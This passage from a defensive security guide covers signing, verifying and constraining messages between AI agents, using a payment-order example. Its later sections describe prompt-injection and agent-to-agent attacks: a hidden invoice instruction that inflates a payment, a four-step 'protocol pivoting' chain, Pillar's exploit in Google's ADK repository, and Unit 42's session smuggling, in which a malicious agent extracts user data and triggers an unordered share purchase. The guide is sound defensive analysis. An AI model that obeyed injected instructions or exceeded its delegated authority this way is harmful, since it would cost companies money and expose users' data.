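If the purchasing agent signs the order itself, the payments agent can detect a change made anywhere along the route. In *Agent Transfer Protocol*, Qiu, Miao and colleagues (2026) tested signatures on stored messages. In their system, which works like email, an agent gives its message to its organisation's server. That server signs the whole message and sends it to the recipient's server, where it waits for collection. In each of five runs, a separate program verified all 20 stored messages and rejected all 60 altered copies.

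The server in that system signs for every agent in the organisation, so whoever operates it could forge an order from any of them. The company should give the signing key to the purchasing agent instead.

A signature doesn't hide the order's contents, so if the gateway or broker must not read them, the purchasing agent also has to encrypt the order with the payments agent's public key. It should put both agents' names in the order, sign it and then encrypt the result, which avoids the fault in Dolev and Yao's first example. The gateway still needs an unencrypted delivery address, and the payments agent should compare that address with the recipient's name inside the order.

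A gateway that can't read the order can't filter or log its contents, so the agents have to do that instead. Hiding a message's contents from the gateway is worthwhile for credentials and personal data. For a payment order, where alteration is the main danger, a signature provides most of the benefit.

### The right agent and the right version

A signature check is useful only with the right public key. A small company can put the payments agent's address and key directly into the purchasing agent's settings, where a false Agent Card can't change them. If there are too many agents to set up this way, the purchasing agent should accept only cards that come from a registry that verifies who publishes each entry and that are signed with a key it already trusts.

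*Agent Capability Negotiation and Binding Protocol (ACNBP)* (Huang, Sheriff and colleagues, 2025) describes how an agent might use such a registry. The agent first searches for candidates, then checks that a trusted authority issued each one's certificate and hasn't revoked it. The agent's opening message includes the protocol version and a signature, so an attacker can't change the version unnoticed. Huang and colleagues assess the design through threat modelling and a worked example. A company that adopts the design has another service to run and trust.

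Both agents also need a minimum protocol version in their settings. Apart from any exceptions for older partners, the purchasing agent must refuse to send an order under version 1, and the payments agent must refuse to accept one.

### The payment order, field by field

Suppose the agents use an in-house message format with nine fields, one of which is a signature that covers the other eight. The table shows what an attacker could do if a field were missing or if the signature didn't cover it.

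| Field | Example | Attack if it is missing or unsigned |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | spiffe://company.example/purchasing | Sign an order with another agent's valid key and put the purchasing agent's name on it |
| Receiver | spiffe://company.example/payments | Send a copy to a second payments agent, which pays again |
| Task | purchase-881 | Move the order to another task whose approval covers a larger payment |
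| Protocol version | company-pay/2 | Relabel the order as version 1, so that the receiver skips newer checks |
| Time | 7 December 2026, 12:00:00 UTC | Redate a copy to get it past a receiver that has restarted and lost its nonces |
| Expiry | 7 December 2026, 12:02:00 UTC | Hold the order back and deliver it days later, or resend it after the receiver has deleted its nonce |
| Nonce | A new 128-bit random value | Send a copy before the order expires and get a second payment |
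| Body | Supplier 4471, €12,000.00, order 881 | Change the supplier or amount, or add an instruction |
| Signature | Made with the purchasing agent's private key | Write an order from scratch |

The version field also names the protocol, so the payments agent won't accept a signature made for another purpose, such as an order in a test system. *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (2026) has similar requirements for instructions that agents sign before submitting a transaction: a unique identifier, a strict expiry time and a link to one particular application.

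Some signature standards let the sender choose which parts of a message to sign. *HTTP Message Signatures* (RFC 9421) warns that an attacker can change any unsigned part without invalidating the signature. The receiver should therefore trust only the signed parts.

### What the receiver checks, and in what order

The payments agent's ordinary software makes these checks before the language model reads the order, and stops at the first failure.

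1. **Format.** The order has all nine fields, none of them repeated, and nothing else.
2. **Version.** The version is at least 2.
3. **Receiver.** The order names this payments agent.
4. **Key.** The software finds the key on file for the named sender and confirms that it is still valid.
5. **Signature.** The signature matches the other eight fields.
6. **Time.** The order isn't dated in the future, apart from a small allowance for clock errors. It hasn't expired, and its lifetime is no longer than two minutes.
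7. **Nonce.** The nonce is new, and the software stores it in the same step.
8. **Authority.** A manager's signed approval for purchase-881 is still in force, names the purchasing agent and covers the amount.
9. **Company records.** The bank account belongs to supplier 4471, and the company hasn't already paid for order 881.

The first three checks discard many bad messages before the slower signature check. The nonce check comes after the signature check so that the software stores nonces only from verified messages. Otherwise, an attacker could copy the nonce from a genuine order, send it first in an invalid message, and cause the payments agent to refuse the genuine order.

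In step 4, the software should also take the signature algorithm from its own settings. The RFC Editor's document describes an attack on receivers that use whichever algorithm the message specifies. The attacker selects a method meant for shared secrets and uses the sender's public key as the secret. A vulnerable receiver checks the result with the same public key and accepts the forgery.

The authority check needs its own evidence, because a valid signature from the purchasing agent doesn't prove that a manager approved the payment. *Authorization Propagation in Agent2Agent Systems* (Donno, Mehmood and Kralevska, 2026) tested this separation with simulated healthcare claims. A patient's agent sent each claim through a hospital's agent to an insurer's agent. Each sender signed its own request, and a separate record of the original authorisation travelled with the claim.

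The system rejected 14 of 15 attacks, including altered amounts, a substituted destination and two kinds of replay. In the attack it missed, the patient's agent appeared to have given the hospital's agent an extra permission to approve reimbursements. The software checked that the right agents were in the chain, but not whether one had gained authority along the way. Donno and colleagues tested that check on its own, but in the complete system an attacker would also have needed the secret key that protected the authorisation record.

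### Why both agents must write the message identically

A signature covers a particular sequence of bytes, and the same order can be written in more than one way. JSON, the text format that most web APIs use, allows both of these:

`{"supplier": "4471", "amount": 12000.00}`

`{"amount":12000,"supplier":"4471"}`

If a purchasing agent signs an order and a gateway then rewrites it in a different form with the same meaning, the signature check fails. Staff who see genuine orders fail may be tempted to turn the check off.

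One remedy is to agree on a single form for signing. *JSON Canonicalization Scheme (JCS)*, by Rundgren, Jordan and Erdtman, sets out rules for this. Software removes the spaces between elements, sorts the fields by name, writes each number in one standard way and encodes the text as UTF-8. Both agents convert the message to this form, without the signature, before they sign or check it. The message can still be sent in its original layout.

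The scheme limits the precision of numbers. In one of its examples, 333333333.33333329 becomes 333333333.3333333. A payment system can avoid this rounding by sending amounts as text, such as "12000.00".

Repeated field names are a security risk. Suppose an attacker adds a second supplier field to a signed order. If the signature software reads only the first field and the payment software reads only the last, the signature looks valid but the money goes to the attacker. The JSON scheme forbids repeated names, and applications that use it must abort if the input contains any.

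Another approach is to sign the exact bytes of a message and check the signature before interpreting the message. A contributor to a mailing list of the W3C, which develops web standards, prefers this approach, arguing that signing an abstract message "massively increases the room for implementations to err" and pointing to flaws in signed XML, an older data format. Signing the exact bytes is safer when nothing between the agents rewrites the message, but signing a standard form is more practical when a gateway or database may reformat it.

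HTTP Message Signatures protects the body of a web request indirectly. The sender puts a hash of the body in a header and signs the header. The receiver must hash the body it received and compare the result with the hash in the header. If it checks only the signature, an attacker can replace an entire payment order in the body and leave the header unchanged.

### What each standard covers

| Standard | What it protects | What the company still has to do |
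|---|---|---|
| TLS 1.3 | The secrecy and integrity of one connection | Protect messages beyond the next gateway |
| HTTP Message Signatures (RFC 9421) | The origin and integrity of the signed parts of a web request | Choose those parts, and check expiry times and nonces |
| DPoP (RFC 9449) | A token, which works only with its owner's key | Protect the body of the request |
| Certificate-bound tokens (RFC 8705) | A token, which works only over a connection that uses its owner's certificate | Protect the contents, and handle gateways that end the connection |
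| Messaging Layer Security (RFC 9420) | The secrecy and integrity of messages within a group | Decide who may join and what each member may do |

A certificate-bound token contains a fingerprint of the agent's certificate, which the server compares with the certificate used for the connection. These tokens suit a company that already uses mutual TLS. DPoP needs no client certificate and puts its proof in the request, so a gateway can pass it on.

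Messaging Layer Security was designed for group chats. The members share keys that the delivery server doesn't have, so the server can't read their messages. The keys change when someone joins or leaves, so a removed member can't read later messages. It could suit a group of agents on a message bus, but for two agents it is simpler to encrypt each message with the receiver's public key.

HTTP Message Signatures does not replace TLS. The RFC Editor notes that signatures do not keep messages secret, whereas TLS does and also makes it harder for an attacker to capture a signed message and replay it. The standard applies only to web requests. For message buses such as Kafka, Kasselman and colleagues suggest a short-lived proof token that an agent signs and binds to a particular message.

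### Current work at the IETF and NIST

Standards bodies are still working out how agents should combine these methods. The IETF's WIMSE group, which deals with the identities of running programs, has based official work on the draft by Kasselman and colleagues, and replaced that draft with its own version in September 2026. In a separate draft, Ni and Liu (2026) consider how to tie an agent's identity to its owner's.

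Another group, AgentProto, deals with sessions between agents. In its slides for the July 2026 IETF meeting, it leaves agent identity to WIMSE, authorisation to the OAuth group, and discovery to a proposed group called DAWN. Participants at that meeting voted 154 to 51 to create AgentProto but rejected its proposed initial scope by 124 to 38, as Hayes reported for the news site Forkast. By October, Qiu and colleagues were describing the group as recently chartered.

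NIST is planning a practical guide. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, asked how organisations should issue, update and revoke agents' keys, and how agents could keep tamper-proof logs. The paper received more than 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo (2026) in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*.

NIST has since published a summary of the responses and is still accepting comments, according to *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, the project's page at NCCoE, the NIST centre that runs it. ("SI" stands for "Super Intelligence", the US administration's name for AI.) The project's first phase covers agents within an enterprise but not external agents from untrusted sources, so it should help with the company's own three agents sooner than with a supplier's.

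### How much does the protection cost?

| Study | What it added | Measured cost |
|---|---|---|
| Donno and colleagues | Signed requests, caller details and an authorisation record | 5.1 ms and 3,357 bytes per request |
| Qiu and colleagues | Signing, checking and delivery through two servers | 2.7 ms more than direct HTTPS |
| *Can the Audit Trail Be Trusted?* | A relay between agents | 0.29 ms per 1 kB message, or 0.53 ms with extra security |
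| *The Provenance Paradox in Multi-Agent LLM Routing* | Delegation terms, such as a deadline and budget | 525 bytes per message and 0.00045 ms per check |
| *MAGIQ* | A post-quantum security protocol for three agents | 336 ms per task |
| *Hardware Keystores for AI Agent Signing Workflows* | Signing on a physical security chip | 1.3 s on average, and up to 178.7 s under load |

Most of these delays are small compared with the time a model takes to respond. *The Provenance Paradox in Multi-Agent LLM Routing* (2026) puts a model call at 0.5 to 5 seconds, so the 5.1 milliseconds that Donno and colleagues measured would add about 1 per cent to the shortest call. The signature on each request accounted for 2.1 of those 5.1 milliseconds. The protocol in *MAGIQ* (2026) added less than 4 per cent to the models' running time, even though the agents ran on different continents.

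Real systems could be slower, because Donno and colleagues left out the network and Qiu and colleagues ran everything on one machine. None of these studies measured mutual TLS by itself. Most of its extra work happens when a connection opens, so agents that keep connections open do that work less often.

Other design choices can affect delivery time far more than the cryptography does. In *Can the Audit Trail Be Trusted?* (2026), the median delivery time through the relay was 265 milliseconds when agents checked for messages every 500 milliseconds, and 31 milliseconds when they checked every 50 milliseconds.

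The security chip is the main exception. It keeps the private key where an attacker can't easily copy it, but *Hardware Keystores for AI Agent Signing Workflows* (2026) found that it slowed down badly when several agents signed at once. When signing takes 178.7 seconds, an order valid for two minutes would expire before it was signed. A software keystore had no such slowdown. One compromise is to use the chip only to obtain short-lived keys and sign individual orders in software.

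Short expiry times can also cause messages to expire before delivery during an outage. Qiu and colleagues' system stopped trying to deliver messages after 290 seconds. When they made the receiving server unreachable for 270 seconds, three or four of the 58 messages expired in each run. If a payment order expires this way, the purchasing agent has to sign a new one, and it should keep the same payment reference so that the bank can recognise a duplicate.

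### Acceptance tests

A company can run these tests on a copy of its system that can't move real money.

| Test | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Send a valid order | The system makes one payment |
| Remove the signature | The payments agent refuses the order |
| Change the amount after signing, then repeat the test for every other field | The payments agent refuses each altered order |
| Sign an order with the reporting agent's key but name the purchasing agent as sender | The payments agent refuses the order |
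| Send the same order twice, then again after a restart and to two copies of the service at once | The system makes one payment in total |
| Deliver a valid order to a different payments agent | That agent refuses it, although the signature is valid |
| Send a newly signed order after the manager's approval has expired | The payments agent refuses the order |
| Order more than the approval allows | The payments agent refuses the order |
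| Offer only protocol version 1, first to one agent and then to the other | Each agent ends the connection before any order is sent |
| Present a certificate with the wrong name or from an unknown authority | The connecting agent ends the connection |
| Publish an order to the payments topic from the reporting program | The broker refuses it |

Tests with only valid orders can't show that the protection works. The RFC Editor points out that a message with a good signature gets through whether or not the software checks the signature, so a check that someone turned off while debugging can go unnoticed. The automatic tests that run before every release should include the invalid orders.

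Each test should break only one rule, as in the eight attacks that Qiu and colleagues tried. If the order for the wrong receiver also has an old nonce, the nonce check may reject it, and the testers may not notice that the receiver check is missing. Likewise, the expired-approval test needs an order with a current time and a valid signature. Qiu and colleagues also confirmed that no rejected message reached the recipient's inbox. The company should check that no rejected order reached the language model or led to a payment, because an error message alone doesn't prove either.

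The team should run the tests with the agents connected directly and again through the gateway, because a gateway might remove a signature it doesn't recognise. It might also add its own signature, leading the payments agent to accept an order that the purchasing agent never signed.

### What to log

According to Kasselman and colleagues, an audit log should record at least the agent's verified identifier, the person or system it acted for, the requested action, the decision, the time and a number that links related events. The minimum also includes any risk assessment that influenced the decision, and any withdrawal of permission and its cause.

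Both agents should also record each order's nonce, protocol version, key identifier and hash, so that investigators can look for interference with messages. Comparing the hashes reveals a changed order without anyone reading its contents. The payments agent should log which check rejected an order. A single failure may be a fault, but many repeated nonces from one address suggest a replay attack.

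Logs should not contain private keys or complete tokens. Kasselman and colleagues recommend recording a token's identifier or hash instead. The company should keep public keys after replacing them, because investigators need the old ones to verify stored orders.

Kasselman and colleagues also require logs that reveal tampering. Each new entry can include the hash of the previous one, so that changing an old entry breaks the chain. The agents should send entries to a separate system that they can't edit. Otherwise, an attacker who takes over the payments agent could rewrite the whole chain.

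### Common failures

Developers often switch off certificate checks because their test servers have no certificate from a public authority. They can instead set up a private authority for testing, as Qiu and colleagues did, and leave the checks on. A test with an invalid certificate will catch checks that someone forgot to switch back on.

Donno and colleagues gave their agents one secret key for both creating and checking authorisation records. In a separate experiment, they let the hospital's agent use that key dishonestly. The agent raised the authorised amount from €120 to €9,000 and produced a valid code for the altered record, which passed every check. The system worked as designed, because a valid code shows only that someone with the shared key created the record. If the manager instead signs the approval with a private key that no agent holds, the purchasing agent can pass the approval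 on but can't increase the amount.

People commonly share their own login details with agents, according to NIST's *Back to the Future*, and the logs then record the agent's actions as the person's.

A long-lived API key is often the quickest way to get a prototype working, but NIST notes that such keys often end up unprotected in configuration files and logs. Kasselman and colleagues call static API keys an antipattern, a common solution that causes more trouble than it solves.

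Automatic renewal limits how long a stolen key is useful. It also prevents outages caused by expired certificates. During each change, the payments agent has to accept both the old and new public keys for a few minutes so that it doesn't refuse orders already on their way. The team should test this changeover, then withdraw a key early and confirm that the payments agent refuses the next order signed with it.

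## What can still go wrong when every message is encrypted, signed and fresh?

Suppose the company has all of these protections in place. Supplier 4471 sends an invoice for order 881 with a visible total of €12,000, but hidden text in the file leads the purchasing agent's model to treat €15,000 as the amount due. The agent writes a payment order for €15,000, and its software signs it.

The payments agent's software runs its nine checks. The first seven concern the message, and they pass because the message is genuine. The last two concern the payment, and they pass too. The manager approved up to €15,000 for this purchase to leave room for delivery costs, the bank account does belong to supplier 4471, and nobody has paid for order 881 yet. The payment therefore goes through, and the company loses €3,000.

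A signature proves who sent a message, but it doesn't prove that the receiver should obey it. The purchasing agent did send this order, but it had been deceived before it signed. Because this is prompt injection rather than interception, the two agents' logs agree. Signing is still worthwhile, because without it an attacker who could reach the payments agent could forge an order without needing the invoice. But only the last two checks limit what a deceived agent can spend. If the hidden text had named another company's bank account, the check against company records would have stopped the payment.

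### When one agent passes on an attacker's instructions

The agent that reads the poisoned text need not be the one that does the damage. Syed Anas Mohiuddin, an independent security researcher, has studied attacks that begin in one protocol and continue in another. He named the technique in a May 2026 preprint, *Protocol Pivoting* (2026), and set out its steps in a draft submitted to the IETF, which lists him as Syed. As Syed (2026), in *Security Considerations for Model Context Protocol (MCP) Implementations in AI Agent Systems*, describes it, the attack has four steps:

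1. An attacker plants an instruction in content that an agent reads.
2. The agent follows it and uses an MCP tool to reach a service inside the company.
3. The agent delegates a task over A2A to a second agent, which gives the task the same trust as any other from that sender.
4. The second agent negotiates with an outside service in the first agent's name.

The second agent receives a properly signed task from another agent and never sees the poisoned content, so a filter that screens only outside documents would not examine the task.

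The draft describes a possible attack but reports no experiment demonstrating it. It also covers a scanner that Mohiuddin wrote to find faulty MCP servers, which he had tried only on test servers built to contain the faults. The draft wrongly says that the MCP specification has no binding security requirements, when it has some for tokens. The IETF has not endorsed the draft, which was due to expire on 3 December 2026.

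In October 2026, Mohiuddin announced that five organisations had fixed the same kind of flaw, server-side request forgery, in their MCP servers after he reported it: Google, JPMorgan Chase, the database company Weaviate, the French government's digital directorate and the Indonesian city of Tangerang. As Stanciuc (2026) explains in *Google, JPMorgan and two governments fixed the same MCP flaw*, an MCP tool with this flaw accepts a web address from an agent and fetches it without checking where it leads. Because the server often sits inside a company's network, whoever influences the agent can make the server contact systems that outsiders can't reach.

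In its advisory, Google rated the severity of its flaw 8.0 out of 10 and credited Mohiuddin. The reports of fixes at JPMorgan and Weaviate come from Mohiuddin himself. He also said that five US federal servers, including one for veterans' claims, had unresolved findings.

These fixes confirm that the second step can work, but they don't show one agent obeying another. Some press coverage blurred that difference. Antipov (2026), in the Russian news report *ИИ-агенты научились заражать друг друга командами через доверительные связи MCP*, wrote that Mohiuddin had shown malicious instructions passing between agents as ordinary work. But the report's two example flaws, Google's and a minor one (rated 2.7) in a server from the security company Rapid7, are each in a single server.

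Mohiuddin predicted in May that teams with no shared code or owner would make the same mistake, and he regards the five fixes as proof. They show that more than one developer has made it, but nobody can tell how common it is without knowing how many servers he examined and found sound.

### A case in Google's own repository

The security company Pillar offers better evidence that one agent can be turned against another. *I'll Just Call You* (Lisichkin, 2026) describes a flaw in the public code repository for Google's Agent Development Kit, which many developers use to build agents. Pillar calls it the first practical case of agent-to-agent exploitation in a production system.

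The repository ran agents at two levels of trust, according to Cyber Security News (2026). A low-privilege agent responded whenever a member of the public proposed a code change or reported a problem, while a high-privilege agent worked only for trusted maintainers. Pillar's researchers found that a prompt injection could make the low-privilege agent call on the high-privilege one. The low-privilege agent used an account like a human collaborator's instead of a restricted bot account, so its request appeared to come from someone with the right to make it.

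An attacker could have used this route to reach credentials and tamper with proposed code changes. OECD's *AI Agent-to-Agent Attack Exposes Security Flaws in Google's ADK for Python* (2026) records that Google deleted the vulnerable workflows and fixed the flaws after Pillar demonstrated the attack. This is stronger evidence than a laboratory demonstration because Pillar found the weakness in a live system, but the researchers carried out the exploit themselves.

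A signature on the first agent's request would not have helped, because the request really came from that agent's account. The company would have the same problem if its purchasing agent read invoices from strangers and its payments agent treated every request from the purchasing agent as a manager's decision.

### Is protocol pivoting a new kind of attack?

In the May preprint, Mohiuddin calls protocol pivoting a "new attack class". But in the June draft, he calls it a "lateral-movement pattern" and acknowledges related work on pivoting within MCP. Lateral movement is a long-established term for intruders using their access to one compromised machine to reach others.

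The argument for calling this problem new is that designers wrote each protocol's security rules as if that protocol operated alone. MCP's rules cover the call to a tool, and A2A's cover the handover to another agent, but neither covers an instruction that enters through one protocol and leaves through the other. A team could test both connections thoroughly and still miss the path between them. The attacker also gains powers that weren't available through the first protocol.

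The attack is arguably not new, since every part of it is familiar. It begins with prompt injection. The second agent's mistake is a version of what the programmer Norm Hardy called the "confused deputy" in 1988, in which a program with authority misuses it on behalf of someone who has none. Others had also studied the gaps between protocols before May 2026. *Cross-protocol Attack Surface Analysis in Multi-agent AI Systems*, published in March 2026, analyses what happens when software translates messages between MCP, A2A and an older agent language, FIPA-ACL. Zheng and Zhang published their tests of combined protocols the same month.

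The argument against the new name is stronger. "Prompt injection that spreads through delegated authority" fully describes the attack, and the case in Google's repository depended on an account's permissions, not on a gap between two protocols. The new name is still useful as a reminder to test the whole path. A defender who treats the attack only as prompt injection might protect just the agents that read outside documents, and leave the payments agent to trust whatever those agents send it.

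### A dishonest partner in a genuine session

A malicious agent can adapt to its victim's answers, whereas an attacker who poisons an invoice has to write the text in advance. Unit 42 demonstrated this in its 2025 work on agent session smuggling, using a financial assistant that delegated news research to a malicious research assistant over A2A.

In the first demonstration, the user asked for a briefing on the AI market. Before returning it, the research assistant sent the financial assistant a series of harmless-looking questions, and the answers gradually revealed the user's earlier conversation, the financial assistant's standing instructions and the details of its tools. In the second demonstration, the research assistant added requirements to the news request, and the financial assistant bought ten shares that the user had not ordered. The user received the news summary both times. The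 developers' screen displayed every step, but an ordinary chat window would probably show only the summary.

Unit 42 found no flaw in A2A itself and had not seen attackers use the method. It reported no success rates, so the demonstrations show that the attack can work but not how reliably. The second demonstration also assumed that the attacker already knew which tools the financial assistant had, though the first showed one way to find out.

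Signed Agent Cards don't help when the research assistant is dishonest or compromised, so the danger is greatest when agents from different companies work together. Unit 42 considers the risk lower where one administrator controls all the agents, as in the company's own group of three. It also considered MCP less exposed because tool servers mostly handle isolated calls, but that difference has narrowed because an MCP server can now reply to a request with a question.

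### Can a model inspect the messages?

Another agent or a separate model could read each message before it reaches the receiver and reject anything suspicious. *To trust or not to trust* (He, Dai and colleagues, 2025) tested a more elaborate version of this check against the interception attack from an earlier project, also led by Pengfei He.

Their method, A-Trust, uses a model's attention weights, the numbers that determine how strongly each earlier word influences what the model computes next. A model has many sets of these weights, known as heads. The researchers measured how much attention each head gave to an incoming message and found that untrustworthy messages tended to receive more. They then assembled more than 20,000 example messages, trained six simple statistical classifiers on some of them and kept the rest for testing. Each classifier estimates whether a message fails on one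 quality: factual accuracy, logical consistency, relevance, freedom from bias, clarity or standard of writing. If any estimate crosses its threshold, the system discards the message.

The table compares A-Trust with two simpler methods. One uses perplexity, which measures how improbable a message's wording is under a language model, and the other prompts a model to rate the message. The ranges are percentages across four sets of tasks and three layouts.

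| Inspection method | Altered messages caught | Genuine messages flagged | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 73.5–94.6 |
| Perplexity | 43.1–62.2 | 2.3–6.3 | 44.6–67.2 |
| Asking a model to rate the message | 52.9–67.7 | 4.2–10.1 | 38.2–63.7 |
| A-Trust | 79.5–87.1 | 6.7–9.6 | 14.1–24.8 |

A model simply asked to judge the messages missed between a third and almost half of the altered ones. A-Trust did much better, but it let the attack through about one time in five.

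False alarms could be a bigger obstacle in practice. Suppose the payments agent receives 1,000 messages a day and an attacker has altered one. If A-Trust flags 7 per cent of genuine messages, staff will face about 70 false alarms for that one real attack. Discarding flagged messages automatically would spare staff the work but block about 70 legitimate requests. The filter also made the groups slightly worse at their tasks. The paper's text says accuracy fell by less than 2 per cent, but its results show the error rate rising by up to 4.1 percentage points.

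The researchers also kept a record of each agent's messages and removed any agent if more than 80 per cent of its messages were flagged over 20 tasks. This cut the interception attack's success rate to between 0.8 and 2.5 per cent, and removed no honest agents when there was no attack. The policy works against an attacker who interferes constantly, but someone who wants one fraudulent payment can behave well the rest of the time. Because the record is tied to the sender's name, an attacker who tampers with an honest agent's messages could also get that agent removed. Signatures would prevent this by exposing the tampering first.

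The experiment was also an easier test than the invoice. The attacker tried to make the group refuse its task, which probably stands out more than a wrong amount, and the main results come from groups running a small model, Llama 3.1 8B. The order for €15,000 is factually wrong but otherwise clear, relevant, consistent and well written. When A-Trust is unsure of a fact, it consults a model that can search Google but not the company's purchase records.

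Unit 42 suggests a different kind of inspection, called context grounding. The software records the purpose of the original request and ends the session if the other agent's instructions drift from it. That should catch a share purchase in the middle of a news request. It would be less likely to catch the inflated payment, because the purchasing agent was supposed to arrange a payment to supplier 4471 for order 881. Unit 42 gives no test results for this defence.

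### Limiting what each sender may request

A fixed limit enforced in code can block a harmful request even if nobody recognises the message as suspicious. Google's guide to its Agent Development Kit gives the example of a customer who asks an agent to refund $10,000 for a damaged order that cost $149. The developer could write "never refund more than the order total" in the agent's standing instructions, but Google warns that prompt injection can override such a rule and that a model update can change how the agent interprets it. Ordinary code that compares the refund with the order total gives the same result however persuasive the request is.

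The company could apply the same idea to its payments agent. Accounts departments commonly compare an invoice with the purchase order and the delivery record before they pay. If the payments agent's software reads the agreed price of €12,000 from a purchase order that existed before the invoice arrived, the hidden text has no effect on the comparison. The purchasing agent must not be able to edit the purchase order, or the same poisoned invoice could lead it to change both figures.

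The limits should depend on the sender as well as the action. In Unit 42's second demonstration, the research assistant's job was to return text, so its messages should not have been able to trigger a share purchase. In Google's repository, the agent that dealt with the public should have had an account with fewer rights. The delegation broker that Dantuluri and Sundi tested enforces this kind of limit on credentials by tying each token to one task.

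Strict limits can block legitimate work, because companies use agents partly to handle cases that nobody wrote a rule for. If delivery adds €80 to the price, a payments agent that approves only exactly €12,000 will refuse a legitimate order. A tolerance of 2 per cent would let the order through, but a dishonest supplier could then overcharge by up to €240 each time. The company has to decide how much loss it will accept in exchange for fewer interruptions.

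Contextual Agent Security, a design by Eugene Bagdasarian and Lillian Tsai, is meant to keep more of that flexibility. It checks each action an agent proposes against the user's intent and plain-language rules before the action runs. Google Cloud now uses it in its Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform, according to *Bagdasarian's Contextual Agent Security Adopted in Google Cloud Gemini Enterprise*, an announcement from UMass Amherst, Bagdasarian's university. Adoption shows that Google finds the approach practical, but the announcement gives no error rates. Plain-language rules can cover more situations than a price comparison, but the system that interprets them can misread them.

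### What a human approval can and can't stop

Unit 42 considers human approval the most effective defence for sensitive actions, if the question reaches the person through a channel the model can't influence. The software should pause the action and show a fixed form in the application or send a notification to the person's phone. If the purchasing agent writes the question, the hidden text can influence its wording too, and the manager might see "Approve the usual payment to supplier 4471?" with no amount.

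The form should copy the supplier, bank account and amount directly from the order that the payments agent will carry out, and show the agreed price beside them. A manager who sees €15,000 next to an agreed price of €12,000 has a good chance of noticing the difference without having to remember what the company agreed to pay.

Approval also takes time. If the company makes 200 payments a day and a manager spends a minute on each, that is more than three hours' work, and the manager will probably start approving without reading. Requiring approval only for payments above €5,000 reduces the work, but an attacker can split €14,700 into three payments of €4,900. A limit on each supplier's daily total would catch that.

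Some attacks never trigger an approval step. In Unit 42's first demonstration, the financial assistant disclosed the user's conversation by answering questions, which an approval rule for payments or trades would not cover. Unit 42 also recommends showing users what their agents are doing as it happens, which might help an attentive person notice such a leak. For most users, it is safer to keep confidential information away from any agent that communicates with outsiders.

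### Is this ordinary security left undone?

Many of the faults in this field look like old mistakes in new software. Web developers dealt with server-side request forgery long before agents existed, and the remedy is still to check the address at the moment of connection and block addresses inside the network. JPMorgan's server had two tools that fetched documents. According to Mohiuddin, one checked addresses against an approved list and the other fetched anything. A routine review could have caught this oversight.

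SecurityWeek takes a similar view of MCP's July revision, reporting that the servers people build on the protocol give attackers more to attack, though the protocol itself isn't becoming more vulnerable. Maxim Zavodchik, who directs threat research at Akamai, told the publication that "critical security boundaries are now entirely dependent on how developers implement them."

Others think agents need more than existing security measures. In *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), the US National Security Agency says that login, permissions and input checks remain necessary, but that agents bring "novel and systemic risks" that established defences "do not adequately address". It gives the example of agents that choose to call new tools while running. Kale, who builds agent systems for companies, worries about attacks that network security tools can't detect. In *MCP's new spec turns a planted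 prompt into a stolen credential* (2026), Kale argues that MCP's July revision moves responsibility for security from the protocol to the developers who use it.

The first group is right about where most companies should start. If a payments agent accepts unsigned requests from anyone, an attacker doesn't need to craft a deceptive invoice, and companies can close that gap without new research. The documented flaws also support this view, since conventional address checks or narrower permissions could have prevented or contained those in the five fixed servers and Google's repository.

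The second group is right that even well-applied conventional measures don't determine which actions the text of a message should be allowed to trigger. An input check can confirm that an amount is a number, but no comparable check can confirm that a paragraph contains no instruction. A firewall would let the €15,000 order through because it is a valid request from a permitted agent to a permitted address.

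They disagree less about remedies. Purchase limits, accounts with narrow permissions and a second person's approval are the most dependable defences against deceived agents, because they don't rely on interpreting language. Companies adopted them before language models existed, since human employees can also be deceived or dishonest. Agents make them more urgent, because a purchasing agent might read hundreds of invoices an hour, and any of them could contain an instruction. Companies also have to apply these limits inside their own networks, between agents they have always trusted.
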